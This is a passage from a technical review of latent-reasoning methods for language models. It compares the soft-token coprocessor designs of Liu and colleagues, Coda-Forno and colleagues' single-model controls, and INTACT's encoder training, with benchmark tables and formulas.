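where b′ and d′ are the soft tokens, and c* and e* are copies of letters from the text. The original six letters attend to themselves and to earlier letters, as usual. The mask for the four added positions is as follows, with 1 where a position may attend and 0 where it may not:

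| | a | b | c | d | e | f | b′ | c* | d′ | e* | Letter to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b′ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| c* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | d |
| d′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | e |
| e* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | f |

The original c comes before b′ in the extended input, so without the mask the model could copy the letter it is supposed to predict. The mask also hides b′ from the group that follows d. Each group can therefore attend only to what would be available in actual use, which is a stretch of text, one set of soft tokens and the beginning of the continuation. Liu and colleagues also adjusted the position numbers so that each group is treated as coming directly after its insertion point.

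The extended input has S + M(N_L + N_A) positions, where S is the length of the original sequence. With 32 soft tokens that is 2,048 + 128 × 48 = 8,192, four times the original length, and with 64 it is six times. Liu and colleagues say this trains everything in one forward pass. Coda-Forno and colleagues object that the coprocessor needs the frozen model's cache before it can start, and the frozen model needs the coprocessor's output before it can predict. "One pass" may refer only to the last stage, in which the frozen model processes all 128 groups together.

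Training ran for 100,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. That is about 210 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of the 2 trillion Google used to train the frozen model.

### Predicting ordinary text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct token, so a perplexity of 11 corresponds to choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Liu and colleagues inserted soft tokens after every token of a validation text and measured perplexity on the tokens that followed. Inserting 32 soft tokens lowered perplexity on the next token from 10.96 to 10.60, which makes the correct token about 3% more probable on average.

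The benefit grew with the number of soft tokens and shrank for tokens further ahead. With 64 soft tokens, perplexity fell by 3.94% for the next token, 2.61% for the 8th, 1.88% for the 16th and 1.20% for the 32nd. With 8 soft tokens, the reduction shrank from 1.53% to 0.55% over the same range. Training optimized only the first 16 predictions, so the soft tokens evidently carry some information that is useful beyond that range. However, the model was given the true text in between, so the test does not show how long the benefit lasts when the model continues from its own output.

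### Benchmark results

On standard benchmarks, Liu and colleagues ran the coprocessor only once, at the end of the prompt, with no task-specific training. The table shows 9 of their 17 benchmarks. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP, which gives partial credit.

| Benchmark | Frozen model alone | 8 soft tokens | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.38 | 23.12 | 24.72 | 26.76 | 31.43 |
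| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 52.00 | 52.24 | 52.34 | 54.61 | 56.70 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 53.69 | 54.91 | 56.23 | 57.37 | 57.77 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50.26 | 52.39 | 53.24 | 54.44 | 54.44 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.50 | 16.78 | 17.00 | 17.18 | 18.56 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 60.29 | 60.83 | 61.43 | 62.05 | 62.23 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 19.51 | 19.51 | 20.73 | 20.73 | 22.56 |
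| BBH (varied hard reasoning tasks) | 42.22 | 42.37 | 42.53 | 42.48 | 42.64 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 51.79 | 51.64 | 51.74 | 52.30 | 52.00 |

With 64 soft tokens, all 17 scores were higher than the frozen model's. The average gain was 2.7 points and the median 2.1, so the 10-point gain on GSM8K is far from typical. With 8 soft tokens, the average gain was only 0.7 points. The results are from 2024 and come from a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the SoftCoT experiments, solves 92% of GSM8K without help.

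The gain on GSM8K with 64 or 32 soft tokens is too large to be chance. If we treat the two scores as independent samples of 1,319 problems each, the gain is 5.9 standard errors with 64 soft tokens, 3.2 with 32, 2.0 with 16, and only 1.1 with 8.

Differences in test conditions can change scores as much as the soft tokens do. The Gemma Team report 24.3% on GSM8K for the same frozen model with five worked examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues measured 21.38% with eight examples, and needed 16 soft tokens to reach 24.72%. On Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the Gemma Team report 71.3% with five examples in the prompt. Liu and colleagues gave no examples and measured 64.01% without soft tokens and 66.61% with 64. The Gemma Team also tried 12 combinations of prompt format and scoring on MMLU and found a standard deviation of 2.1 points for this model. Liu and colleagues' MMLU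 gain of 4.7 points with 64 soft tokens is larger than that, but their gains with 16 or fewer are not.

Liu and colleagues describe the gains as particularly large on reasoning-intensive tasks, but the scores only partly support this. GSM8K fits the description, but BBH, a set of tasks chosen for their difficulty, many of which require multi-step reasoning, improved by just 0.4 points. TriviaQA, which mostly tests factual recall, improved by 1.9 points, about as much as MATH. A coprocessor trained to predict text may well help with many things at once, including knowledge and the expected form of an answer.

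Results improved with more soft tokens. On GSM8K, going from 16 to 32 added 2.0 points, and going from 32 to 64 added another 4.7. SoftCoT showed no such trend. Part of the improvement may come from training, because each soft token has its own learned vector and using more of them also increases the computation on each training sequence.

### What the design tests changed

Liu and colleagues tested several alternatives, all with 32 soft tokens:

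| System | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 21.38 |
| Pause tokens | 22.37 |
| Coprocessor given last-layer states instead of the cache | 23.20 |
| Coprocessor trained with LoRA, rank 64 | 23.35 |
| Coprocessor trained with LoRA, rank 128 | 24.03 |
| Coprocessor trained from random weights | 25.78 |
| Coprocessor trained from a copy of the frozen model | 26.76 |

Pause tokens, which are the same for every question, raised the GSM8K score by one point but made the model worse at predicting text, increasing perplexity from 10.96 to 11.63. This fits the finding by Goyal and colleagues that pause tokens help little when they are added after pretraining, but it also makes them a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues attribute the coprocessor's advantage to soft tokens that depend on the input. The coprocessor also adds two billion trainable weights and 26 layers of computation, and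 the comparison does not separate their effects from that of input-dependent tokens.

A coprocessor that started from random weights, with no knowledge of language, scored within one point of the copied one, a difference of 13 problems. With 64 soft tokens, the difference was 1.6 points on GSM8K and 0.07 on MMLU, and the randomly initialized coprocessor scored higher on 6 of the 16 benchmarks in that comparison. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the training, not from the copied model's abilities. The training was long enough to make up for the random start. By the Gemma Team's figures, a model of this size uses computation most efficiently when trained on about 50 billion tokens, and the coprocessor received four times that.

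The LoRA result supports the same conclusion. Although LoRA starts from the copied weights, it did worse than training all the weights from scratch. It saves memory because the coprocessor can share the frozen model's weights and store only LoRA's small added matrices. At rank 128 (the rank sets the size of those matrices), LoRA kept about half of the gain. This version is the closest to a small auxiliary module, but it still has to run all 26 layers.

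Another test replaced the cache with the frozen model's last-layer hidden states, and two thirds of the gain on GSM8K disappeared. Liu and colleagues suspect that the last layer holds less information than the cache. In Gemma-2 2B, the cache stores 53,248 numbers per position (26 layers, each with 1,024 for keys and 1,024 for values), while the last hidden state has 2,304. Some of the loss may also come from the change in format. The coprocessor received the states as input vectors, and last-layer states can be poor inputs, as Su and colleagues found with Qwen3-1.7B.

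Liu and colleagues chose the 16-token prediction window because it scored highest on GSM8K when they used 16 soft tokens. Windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens gave 24.03%, 24.11%, 24.72% and 23.73%, and differences this small could easily be chance. Appending "Let's think step by step" to the prompt gave 23.20% on GSM8K, 1.5 points less than 16 soft tokens. That difference is less than one standard error, so it could also be chance.

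The other comparison used LoRA to fine-tune both systems on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, updating the language model in the system without a coprocessor and only the coprocessor in the system that had one. The system with the coprocessor scored considerably higher on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the frozen weights preventing overfitting, but that system had also scored higher before the fine-tuning and had twice as many weights.

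### Running offline or in parallel

In the abstract, Liu and colleagues write that the coprocessor "can operate offline and asynchronously", and they kept this wording in the 2025 conference version. In the body of the paper, they describe this only as a potential use. In offline operation, the coprocessor could, for example, process the cache of a long document before anyone asks a question about it. In asynchronous operation, the frozen model would keep generating while the coprocessor computes, and the soft tokens would join the cache when they are ready. Freezing the model helps with both, because the model produces the same cache with or without a coprocessor and can continue without the soft tokens.

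Liu and colleagues tested neither mode. In their benchmarks, the frozen model waited at the end of the prompt for the soft tokens, and the paper reports no speed measurements. The closest evidence is the lower perplexity 32 tokens ahead, but in that test the soft tokens came directly after the last token the coprocessor had processed. In asynchronous operation, they would come after tokens the coprocessor had not seen, and the training never included that arrangement.

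Running the coprocessor in the background would also save little time. The coprocessor computes all its soft tokens in one pass, and the frozen model needs one more to process them, so the delay should be about as long as generating a few words. Background running would matter more for a coprocessor that worked longer or more often. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) calls a module after every line of written reasoning. This module is smaller than the main model, and instead of adding soft tokens it rewrites the cache entries for the latest step and for the earlier positions that step attended to most. It improved mathematics scores by up to 6.6 points.

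Preparing offline does work with text. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split mathematics problems into a background story and a question, and had a model write down useful inferences from the story before it saw the question. On two sets of such problems, the model then needed about a fifth as many tokens after seeing the question to reach the same accuracy. The gain was larger when the question was easy to guess from the story. Preparing in advance was slightly worse on the easier of the two sets when the model had a large budget for thinking after the question. A coprocessor working offline would also have to guess what to prepare, and would have 64 vectors in which to store the result.

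*The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) ran two frozen models in parallel to play Atari games. A fast model with 9 billion parameters chose about 15 moves per second, while a slow reasoning model with 8 billion parameters finished assessing the game roughly once a second. After each assessment, a trained projection turned the slow model's hidden states into eight soft tokens, which the fast model reused until the next set arrived. The soft tokens lengthened the fast model's step from 33 to 38 milliseconds. However, the two models shared a graphics processor, and competition for it slowed the system far more than the soft tokens did.

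The soft tokens' effect on play depended on the game. Replacing them with zeros lowered the score from 666 to 408 in Ms. Pac-Man but raised it from 360 to 1,013 in River Raid. The tokens also changed by only 3 to 8% from one assessment to the next, and mostly encoded which game was running. So a system can run in parallel without passing on much new reasoning.

### The missing control

Liu and colleagues compared their system with Gemma-2 2B as Google released it. The combined system had nearly twice as many weights, and its coprocessor had trained on 210 billion further tokens. Accuracy on GSM8K rose steadily during that training. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that the comparison therefore mixes the effect of a second network with the effect of more training.

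The training target also differed. Google had trained Gemma-2 2B to reproduce a larger model's probabilities for each next token, whereas the coprocessor was trained on the actual next tokens. Some of the drop in perplexity could come from this change, and that part might not require a second network.

The obvious control is to unfreeze Gemma-2 2B, continue training it on the same 210 billion tokens with the same kind of loss, and compare it with the augmented system. If the single model improved just as much, the coprocessor would have no benefit beyond the extra training. Liu and colleagues did not run this control, but Coda-Forno and colleagues ran a version of it on two smaller models.

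## A controlled test of two models against one

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran the missing control on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and on a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. They tested whether a separate network improves reasoning, or whether a single network does as well with the same training data and number of soft tokens.

### Five systems

They built five systems from each model:

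| System | Main model | Second network | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | trained | none | none |
| Single model | trained | none | learned constants |
| Cache augmentation | frozen | coprocessor | coprocessor's last-layer states, used as input vectors |
| Cache extension | frozen | coprocessor | coprocessor's keys and values, added in every layer |
| Joint training | trained | coprocessor | as in cache augmentation |

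Cache augmentation reproduces the design of Liu and colleagues. Cache extension changes how the coprocessor's work reaches the frozen model. In each layer ℓ, the program appends the coprocessor's keys and values to those of the frozen model:

K_ℓ = [K_ℓ(main); K_ℓ(coprocessor)], V_ℓ = [V_ℓ(main); V_ℓ(coprocessor)]

Coda-Forno and colleagues expected this change to strengthen the coprocessor's influence, because an input vector enters the frozen model only at the first layer. The change also removes the doubled depth of cache augmentation, because the frozen model's layer ℓ now reads directly from the coprocessor's layer ℓ, making the longest chain of computation no deeper than one model.

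The single model amounts to prompt tuning with an unfrozen model. It has about half as many weights as the systems with a coprocessor.

Coda-Forno and colleagues trained all five systems on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used 40 billion tokens for GPT-2 and 8 billion for Qwen-3, compared with about 210 billion in the original work. The systems with soft tokens used 16 at each insertion point. For the two-model systems, they ran the main model, the coprocessor and the main model again in three separate passes. This takes about three times as long as a single pass but forces the information to go through the coprocessor.

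### Predicting text and answering general questions

Cache augmentation lowered GPT-2's perplexity by about 2 and Qwen-3's by about 2.5. Continued pretraining, which used no second network or soft tokens, lowered perplexity by about 1.5 more. On this measure, training the original model worked better than freezing it and training a second network of the same size alongside it.

The test put the frozen model at a greater disadvantage than the original experiment did. Gemma-2 2B had already learned from its coprocessor's training data, but GPT-2 was trained before FineWeb-Edu existed. Perplexity fell about ten times as much as in the original work, and much of that drop may reflect adaptation to a new kind of text, which changing the main model's own weights does directly.

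Benchmark scores agree with this result for GPT-2 but show the opposite for Qwen-3. The averages below cover four tests of common sense and one of school science, ARC-Easy.

| System | GPT-2, ARC-Easy | GPT-2, average | Qwen-3, ARC-Easy | Qwen-3, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 54.2 | 47.5 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| Single model | 55.6 | 48.1 | 37.2 | 40.7 |
| Cache augmentation | 45.0 | 44.8 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
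| Cache extension | 48.2 | 46.3 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| Joint training | 55.8 | 48.5 | 53.1 | 49.4 |

With GPT-2, every system with a trained main model beat both systems with a frozen one. ARC-Easy accounts for two thirds of the gap between continued pretraining and cache augmentation. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports a score of 39.7% on that test for GPT-2 without further training, though its scoring rules may differ. The educational web pages apparently taught the models some school science, and the trained main models learned more of it than the frozen ones could gain from their added parts. This is a difference in knowledge and is weak evidence about reasoning.

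With Qwen-3, joint training and cache extension beat the single model by 8.7 and 6.5 points, respectively. Coda-Forno and colleagues write that the single model "equals or exceeds" cache extension and nearly matches joint training. This is true of perplexity and of GPT-2's scores, but not of Qwen-3's scores.

However, the Qwen-3 comparison has a weak baseline. Guessing would average about 37% on these tests, so the single model was barely better than chance. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that Qwen-3's extensive earlier training left it fragile when the data changed. This could explain why the frozen versions did better, but not why joint training, which also changed Qwen-3's weights, did best.

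### School mathematics and logic

For the reasoning tests, Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned the systems with Coconut's staged schedule, replacing the first four written steps with 12 soft tokens.

| System | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA | Qwen-3, GSM8K | Qwen-3, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache augmentation | 16.5 | 52.6 | 22.4 | 81.0 |
| Cache extension | 12.0 | 54.1 | 24.0 | 79.0 |
| Joint training | 31.5 | 99.0 | 38.6 | 99.5 |
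| Single model | 26.5 | 97.7 | 38.5 | 99.5 |
| Coconut, for comparison | 34.1 | 97.0 | – | – |

On GSM8K with GPT-2, joint training beat the single model by five points (2.8 standard errors). With Qwen-3, the difference was about one problem.

ProsQA offers two possible answers to each question, so both frozen GPT-2 systems were close to guessing. The near-perfect scores are no evidence for soft tokens, because Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same kind of schedule without latent steps and it reached 95.5%. On GSM8K, the version without latent steps scored 21.6%, so most of the single model's 26.5% probably comes from the training schedule and the changes to its weights.

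The GSM8K results are easier to interpret when arranged by the two things that vary, with GPT-2's score first and Qwen-3's second:

| Main model | Constant soft tokens | Soft tokens from a coprocessor |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | not tested | 16.5 / 22.4 |
| Trained | 26.5 / 38.5 | 31.5 / 38.6 |

Unfreezing the main model in a system with a coprocessor improved GPT-2 by 15 points and Qwen-3 by 16. Adding a coprocessor to a trained model improved GPT-2 by 5 points and Qwen-3 by 0.1. Training the main model therefore mattered far more than having a second network.

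The empty cell matters most for SoftCoT and similar systems, because it would show whether a coprocessor does better than prompt tuning when the main model has to stay frozen. The closest available evidence is the pause-token comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which the coprocessor scored 4.4 points higher on GSM8K. Their result is compatible with the later study, because a second network could help a frozen model but be unnecessary when the main model is trained.

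Training on general text was poor preparation for these tests. The jointly trained GPT-2 system scored 26.0% on GSM8K when it started from the weights it had after the 40 billion tokens, compared with 31.5% when it started from the released weights. The same change lowered Qwen-3's score on ProsQA from 99.5% to 88.3%. Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect that what the soft tokens had learned to do for ordinary text did not match what the staged schedule required.

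### Countdown

The test used a number puzzle called Countdown, whose difficulty can be raised in steps. The system must combine all the given numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to reach a target. For example, given 19, 36, 55 and 7 and a target of 65, it can answer 55 + 36 − 7 − 19.

For n numbers there are n! orders, 4^(n−1) choices of operation, and 2, 5 or 14 ways to place the brackets when n is 3, 4 or 5. That gives 192, 7,680 and 430,080 expressions, though many are equivalent. A system that searched among intermediate results should do better with more places to store them, especially on larger puzzles.

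Coda-Forno and colleagues trained on 262,144 puzzles for each setting, without a staged schedule, and tested on 1,024 others. Accuracy fell sharply in every system as the puzzles grew. It rose slightly with more soft tokens up to eight, but was lower with 16 than with eight. The single model's accuracy stayed very close to that of the two-model systems throughout.

Extra soft tokens did not help with word problems either. GSM8K accuracy was roughly flat between 4 and 16 soft tokens. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, the jointly trained Qwen-3 system fell from about 28% with two soft tokens to below 20% with 16. Yet perplexity on general text kept improving with more soft tokens. Liu and colleagues had seen GSM8K accuracy rise with the number of soft tokens on their larger frozen model, so accuracy may not stay flat at other model sizes.

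These curves compare separately trained systems, so they don't show how much any one system uses its soft tokens. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes a more direct test, which cuts a trained model's latent reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the task may be too easy, or the gains may come from the training procedure.

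### Measuring whether soft tokens specialize

If the soft tokens held different intermediate results, one might expect their vectors to differ systematically. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured this in two ways on the jointly trained system.

The first is overlap. For soft token i, they collected its vectors over all test examples, subtracted the average, and found the smallest set of directions that accounts for at least 97% of the remaining variation. They then calculated how much of soft token j's variation lies in those directions:

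H_ij = ‖X_j P_i‖² / ‖X_j‖²

X_j holds soft token j's centered vectors, one per row, and P_i projects onto soft token i's directions. The overlap is the average of H_ij over all pairs of different soft tokens. It is 0 when their directions are completely separate and 1 when they are shared.

The second measure, the silhouette score, shows whether each soft token's vectors form a separate cluster. For one vector, let a be its average distance to the other vectors of the same soft token, and b its average distance to the vectors of the nearest other soft token. The vector's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the silhouette score is the average over all vectors. It approaches 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and is negative when they are mixed.

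Suppose soft token 1 is (2, 0) for one question and (−2, 0) for another, while soft token 2 is (3, 1) and (−3, −1) for the same two questions. Soft token 1 varies only horizontally, and the horizontal direction accounts for 3²/(3² + 1²) = 0.9 of soft token 2's variation, so the overlap is 0.9. For the vector (2, 0), the distance to soft token 1's other vector is a = 4, and the mean distance to soft token 2's vectors is b = (1.41 + 5.10)/2 = 3.26. The silhouette score is therefore (3.26 − 4)/4 = −0.19.

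If we add 10 to the second coordinate of soft token 2 for both questions, the overlap is still 0.9, because subtracting the average removes the shift. But b rises to 10.7, and the score for (2, 0) becomes 0.63. The two clusters are now far apart, although the added constant contains no information about either question.

The table below shows the measurements. Its last column gives the average number of directions each soft token needed in GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers.

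| Training | Overlap | Silhouette | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.987 | −0.17 | about 2 |
| GSM8K with the staged schedule | 0.914 | 0.02 | about 161 |
| Countdown with four numbers | 0.938 | 0.45 | about 60 |

After training on general text, all 16 soft tokens varied in nearly the same two directions. The overlap of 0.99 is too high to be chance, since two random directions out of 768 would capture about 0.3% of another soft token's variation. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the soft tokens were largely redundant and mostly made predictions more confident.

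High overlap does not prove redundancy, though. For example, both soft tokens could vary only along the horizontal axis, with the first taking the values 1, 1, −1, −1 across four questions and the second 1, −1, 1, −1. Their overlap would be exactly 1, but neither value could be predicted from the other, and the main model can distinguish the tokens by position. The soft tokens could therefore carry different information along the same directions. Measuring the correlation between their values across questions would test this.

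The staged schedule raised joint training's GSM8K accuracy from 11.2% to 31.5%, while the silhouette rose from −0.05 to 0.02. It is unclear whether the small change in geometry contributed to the large gain. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) addresses a similar problem in Coconut by replacing the fed-back states with learned constants and keeping the schedule. If a pattern remains after that replacement, its presence alone does not show that feeding states back caused it. The overlap results have no comparable control.

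### Forcing the soft tokens apart

Coda-Forno and colleagues next added a penalty for similarity to the training loss. With each soft token scaled to length one and written z_i, the penalty for N soft tokens is

L_orth = 1/(N(N − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} (z_i · z_j)²

and the total loss is L_prediction + λ L_orth. Two soft tokens at an angle of 60 degrees give a penalty of 0.25, and perpendicular ones give zero. Because of the scaling, making the vectors longer does not reduce the penalty, as it can in SoftCoT++.

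On Countdown with four numbers and 16 soft tokens, a strong penalty (λ = 3) raised accuracy from 51.1% to 62.6%. The gain is 5.3 standard errors for a test of 1,024 puzzles, not counting variation between training runs. The penalty also removed the decline at 16 soft tokens, so accuracy again rose steadily with the number of tokens. The system trained with the penalty improved more slowly at first but kept improving after the ordinary system had leveled off.

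The penalty did not help on the other tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed around 30.4% at every penalty strength, and perplexity on general text got worse as the penalty grew. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that ordinary language modeling favors redundant soft tokens, and that the staged schedule on GSM8K may already impose a structure that conflicts with the penalty.

They regard the Countdown gain as proof that a coprocessor can carry out structured reasoning once its soft tokens are kept distinct. Their measurements are also consistent with a simpler explanation. With the strong penalty, the overlap fell to 0.55 and the silhouette rose to 0.99, which means that a soft token's vectors for different puzzles were about a hundred times closer to one another than to those of the nearest other soft token. Each soft token had therefore become almost constant across puzzles, relative to the distances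 between different soft tokens.

A jointly trained main model could still use small differences between the soft tokens for different puzzles. It could also have gained just from having 16 clearly marked positions to compute in, which learned constants would provide without a coprocessor. Replacing each soft token with its average over all puzzles would distinguish the two explanations, as the blacked-out pictures did for Tsimpoukelli and colleagues' image system. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not report that test.

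### Does a second network mostly add compute?

They conclude that current two-model designs "mostly add compute" and do not qualitatively improve reasoning. The strongest evidence is the small difference between joint training and the single model, especially on GSM8K with Qwen-3. They also trained a larger GPT-2 with about 254 million parameters, as many as the main model and coprocessor combined. As a single model with soft tokens, it reached a lower perplexity than joint training.

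That last comparison favors the larger model, as they acknowledge, because all its layers were trained together from the start, whereas half of the two-model system began from random weights. They also report only the larger model's perplexity, so we don't know whether it would reason better. No comparison in the study holds computation fixed. The five-point lead of joint training on GSM8K with GPT-2 could come from extra weights, extra depth or soft tokens that depend on the question.

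The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that, for reasoning tasks at this scale, a second network of equal size adds little once the main model itself is trained. Coconut's result is consistent with this: with a single GPT-2, and so half the weights, it scored slightly higher than joint training on GSM8K. However, joint training needs only three passes, no matter how many soft tokens it uses.

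The single model's weights changed throughout training, so it cannot stand in for a frozen model. On GSM8K it beat cache augmentation by 10 points with GPT-2 and 16 with Qwen-3, which is strong evidence that freezing very small models hurts their performance on tasks they have not learned. The coprocessors may also have been undertrained. Starting from random weights made little difference in the original work, but these coprocessors were trained on at most 40 billion tokens, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they started from random weights or from a copy.

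Freezing did have one advantage, which appeared when GPT-2 was tested on texts longer than those used in training. The frozen GPT-2 with cache extension still performed well at 1.5 times the training length and got only slightly worse at twice that length. The jointly trained GPT-2 deteriorated rapidly as soon as texts exceeded the training length. With Qwen-3, which represents positions differently, both systems could handle the longer texts.

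These reasoning tests were also unusually hard for the frozen models. GPT-2 had not been trained on mathematics problems, and the soft tokens replaced most of the written steps, so the coprocessor had to do nearly all the reasoning and produce a result that GPT-2 could use without training. The frozen GPT-2 with cache augmentation scored 16.5%, the same accuracy Hao and colleagues measured for a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. SoftCoT's frozen Llama, by contrast, could already solve about 80% of the same problems and still wrote out its steps. *INTACT* (2026) also starts from capable frozen models and keeps part of their written reasoning. Its small encoder improved the accuracy of all four models tested, and on the larger ones it outperformed the other latent-reasoning methods in the comparison.

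## INTACT: soft tokens that replace written steps

The auxiliary module in *INTACT* is an encoder with 107 million parameters that takes the frozen model's hidden states as input, whereas SoftCoT's assistant processes the question separately from the frozen model. The encoder produces 16 soft tokens in four blocks of four, and the frozen model processes each block before the encoder computes the next, while SoftCoT's assistant produces all its soft tokens in one pass. Kutay Tire and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin trained each block to have the same effect on the frozen model as one written step of a solution.

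### From 60 positions to 76

Let x be the question and v_j the j-th block of soft tokens. The encoder f computes each block as

v_j = f_j(H(x, v_1, …, v_{j−1})), for j = 1, …, 4

where H stands for the frozen model's last-layer hidden states over everything in its input so far.

For a question of 60 tokens, the frozen model computes 60 hidden states and passes them to the encoder, which returns a block of four soft tokens. The program appends these to the input, and the frozen model computes hidden states for the four new positions. The encoder then receives all 64 hidden states and returns the second block. The third and fourth blocks bring the input to 72 and then 76 positions. The frozen model then generates its reasoning and answer as text, without using the encoder again.

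The encoder first uses a linear map to convert each hidden state to 1,024 numbers. Each block has its own four learned query vectors, which pass through six layers. In every layer, they attend to the converted hidden states and to one another. A final linear map takes the results into the frozen model's embedding space, and the encoder then rescales them all to a single length learned during training. This removes the mismatch in length that Su and colleagues measured between hidden states and embeddings. The four blocks share all the encoder's weights except the queries.

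Building the blocks in sequence allows a long computation. With the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B as the frozen model, the path from the question to the last soft token runs through 4 × (16 + 6) = 88 layers, compared with 16 in SoftCoT's assistant of the same size. The encoder has about 13 times as many trainable parameters as SoftCoT's projection, but INTACT needs no second language model. Each encoder works only with the frozen model it was trained for.

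### Stage 1: matching the effect of written steps

The main training data came from GSM8K-Aug, a set of 385,000 school mathematics problems whose solutions are short lists of calculations. The solution to the problem about John's running speed from the SoftCoT section would be 3/2 = 1.5, 1.5 × 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 60/6 = 10.

Suppose the encoder is learning to replace the first two steps. The frozen model runs twice on the rest of the solution, which consists of "3 + 3 = 6, 60/6 = 10" and the answer. In the first run, this text follows the question and the two written steps. In the second run, two blocks of soft tokens replace the written steps. Training adjusts the encoder to bring the frozen model's predictions in the second run closer to those in the first.

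For a solution with steps z_1, …, z_S and answer y, let u be the text that remains after step i. The mismatch between two contexts A and B is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over the tokens of u:

D(A ‖ B; u) = (1/|u|) Σ_t KL( p(· | A, u_<t) ‖ p(· | B, u_<t) )

and the substitution loss at depth i is

L_sub = D( [x, z_1, …, z_i] ‖ [x, v_1, …, v_i]; u )

The divergence between two next-token distributions p and q is Σ p log(p/q). If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.9 with the written steps and 0.6 with the soft tokens, that position contributes 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.23, treating all other tokens as a single token. Raising 0.6 to 0.8 reduces the contribution to 0.04.

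The soft tokens need not resemble the written steps, as long as they lead the model to similar predictions afterward, either by supplying an intermediate result or in some other way. A model that has just processed terse calculations predicts more of them, so soft tokens can also lower the loss by inducing that style. SoftCoT's loss has a similar weakness.

At least one written step must remain as a target, so training four blocks requires a solution with five or more steps. Only 8.3% of the usable examples have that many. Tire and colleagues therefore grouped the examples by number of steps and sampled the groups equally. For each batch, they updated the encoder at depth one, recomputed the first block, updated the encoder again at depth two, and so on.

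The soft tokens' position numbers also differ between training and actual use. Written steps take up more positions than the soft tokens that replace them, so Stage 1 shifts the soft tokens' position numbers to keep the remaining text in the same place in both runs. The shift grows from 3 positions at depth one to 14 at depth four. In actual use, the soft tokens directly follow the question.

### The preservation term

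The substitution loss always gives the model the correct preceding text. It therefore cannot detect soft tokens that make the model go wrong when it generates freely. To catch such failures, Tire and colleagues had the frozen model write a full continuation ŷ after all four blocks, then compared its predictions along that text with and without the soft tokens:

L_pre = D( x ‖ [x, v_1, …, v_4]; ŷ )

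At depth four, the total loss is L_sub + β L_pre, with β between 0.28 and 0.34 depending on the model. Soft tokens with no effect would make L_pre zero but leave L_sub high, because the model would predict the remaining steps as if the earlier ones were missing.

Tire and colleagues tested this term on Qwen2.5-3B by leaving it out or computing it on other texts. Each row with an encoder comes from one training run, after Stage 1 only. The third column is the average over SVAMP and MultiArith, which contain simpler word problems, and GSM-Hard, which is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers.

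| Text used for the preservation term | GSM8K | Other three sets | Tokens generated on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model without soft tokens, for comparison | 77.6 | 74.6 | 273 |
| None (term left out) | 42.9 | 54.5 | 80 |
| Reference solution | 74.0 | 69.1 | 240 |
| Text generated without soft tokens | 76.2 | 76.2 | 309 |
| Text generated with soft tokens | 78.8 | 75.5 | 246 |

Without the term, the output fell sharply to 80 tokens and accuracy to 42.9%. GSM8K-Aug solutions average about 31 tokens, so the soft tokens may have pushed the model toward the terse style of the training data, in which it reasons less well. With the reference solution as the text, accuracy was still below the unaided model's.

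The choice between the last two rows is less clear. Across three training runs with the final design, Stage 1 accuracy on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 2.0 points on this model, so one run of each design isn't enough to tell whether a 2.6-point difference is real. The same applies to the number of soft tokens per block. Blocks of one or eight tokens reached 73.7%, but blocks of two reached 78.0%, close to the 78.8% for blocks of four. Tire and colleagues chose four because it was the only size that both improved accuracy and shortened the output in this test.

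### Stage 2: reinforcement on correct answers

Stage 1 makes the soft tokens imitate written steps, whether or not this leads to a correct answer. Stage 2 trains the same encoder on correctness alone. For each question, the frozen model samples eight solutions, and each receives a reward r of 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. The program compares each reward with the group's average r̄ and standard deviation σ:

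A_g = (r_g − r̄)/(σ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight solutions are right, then r̄ = 0.25 and σ = 0.43, so each right solution gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The loss is

L_RL = −(1/8) Σ_g A_g (1/|ŷ_g|) Σ_t log p(ŷ_{g,t} | x, v_1, …, v_4, ŷ_{g,<t})

Lowering it makes right solutions more probable and wrong ones less probable. If all eight solutions are right or all are wrong, every A is zero and the encoder learns nothing from the question. Tire and colleagues therefore sampled four solutions for each of 3,000 questions beforehand and kept only the questions that had both right and wrong solutions, which left between 1,473 and 1,906 questions per run.

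Dividing by the length |ŷ_g| gives each token of a short correct solution more weight than each token of a long one. This may favor short solutions, even though the loss has no explicit reward for brevity.

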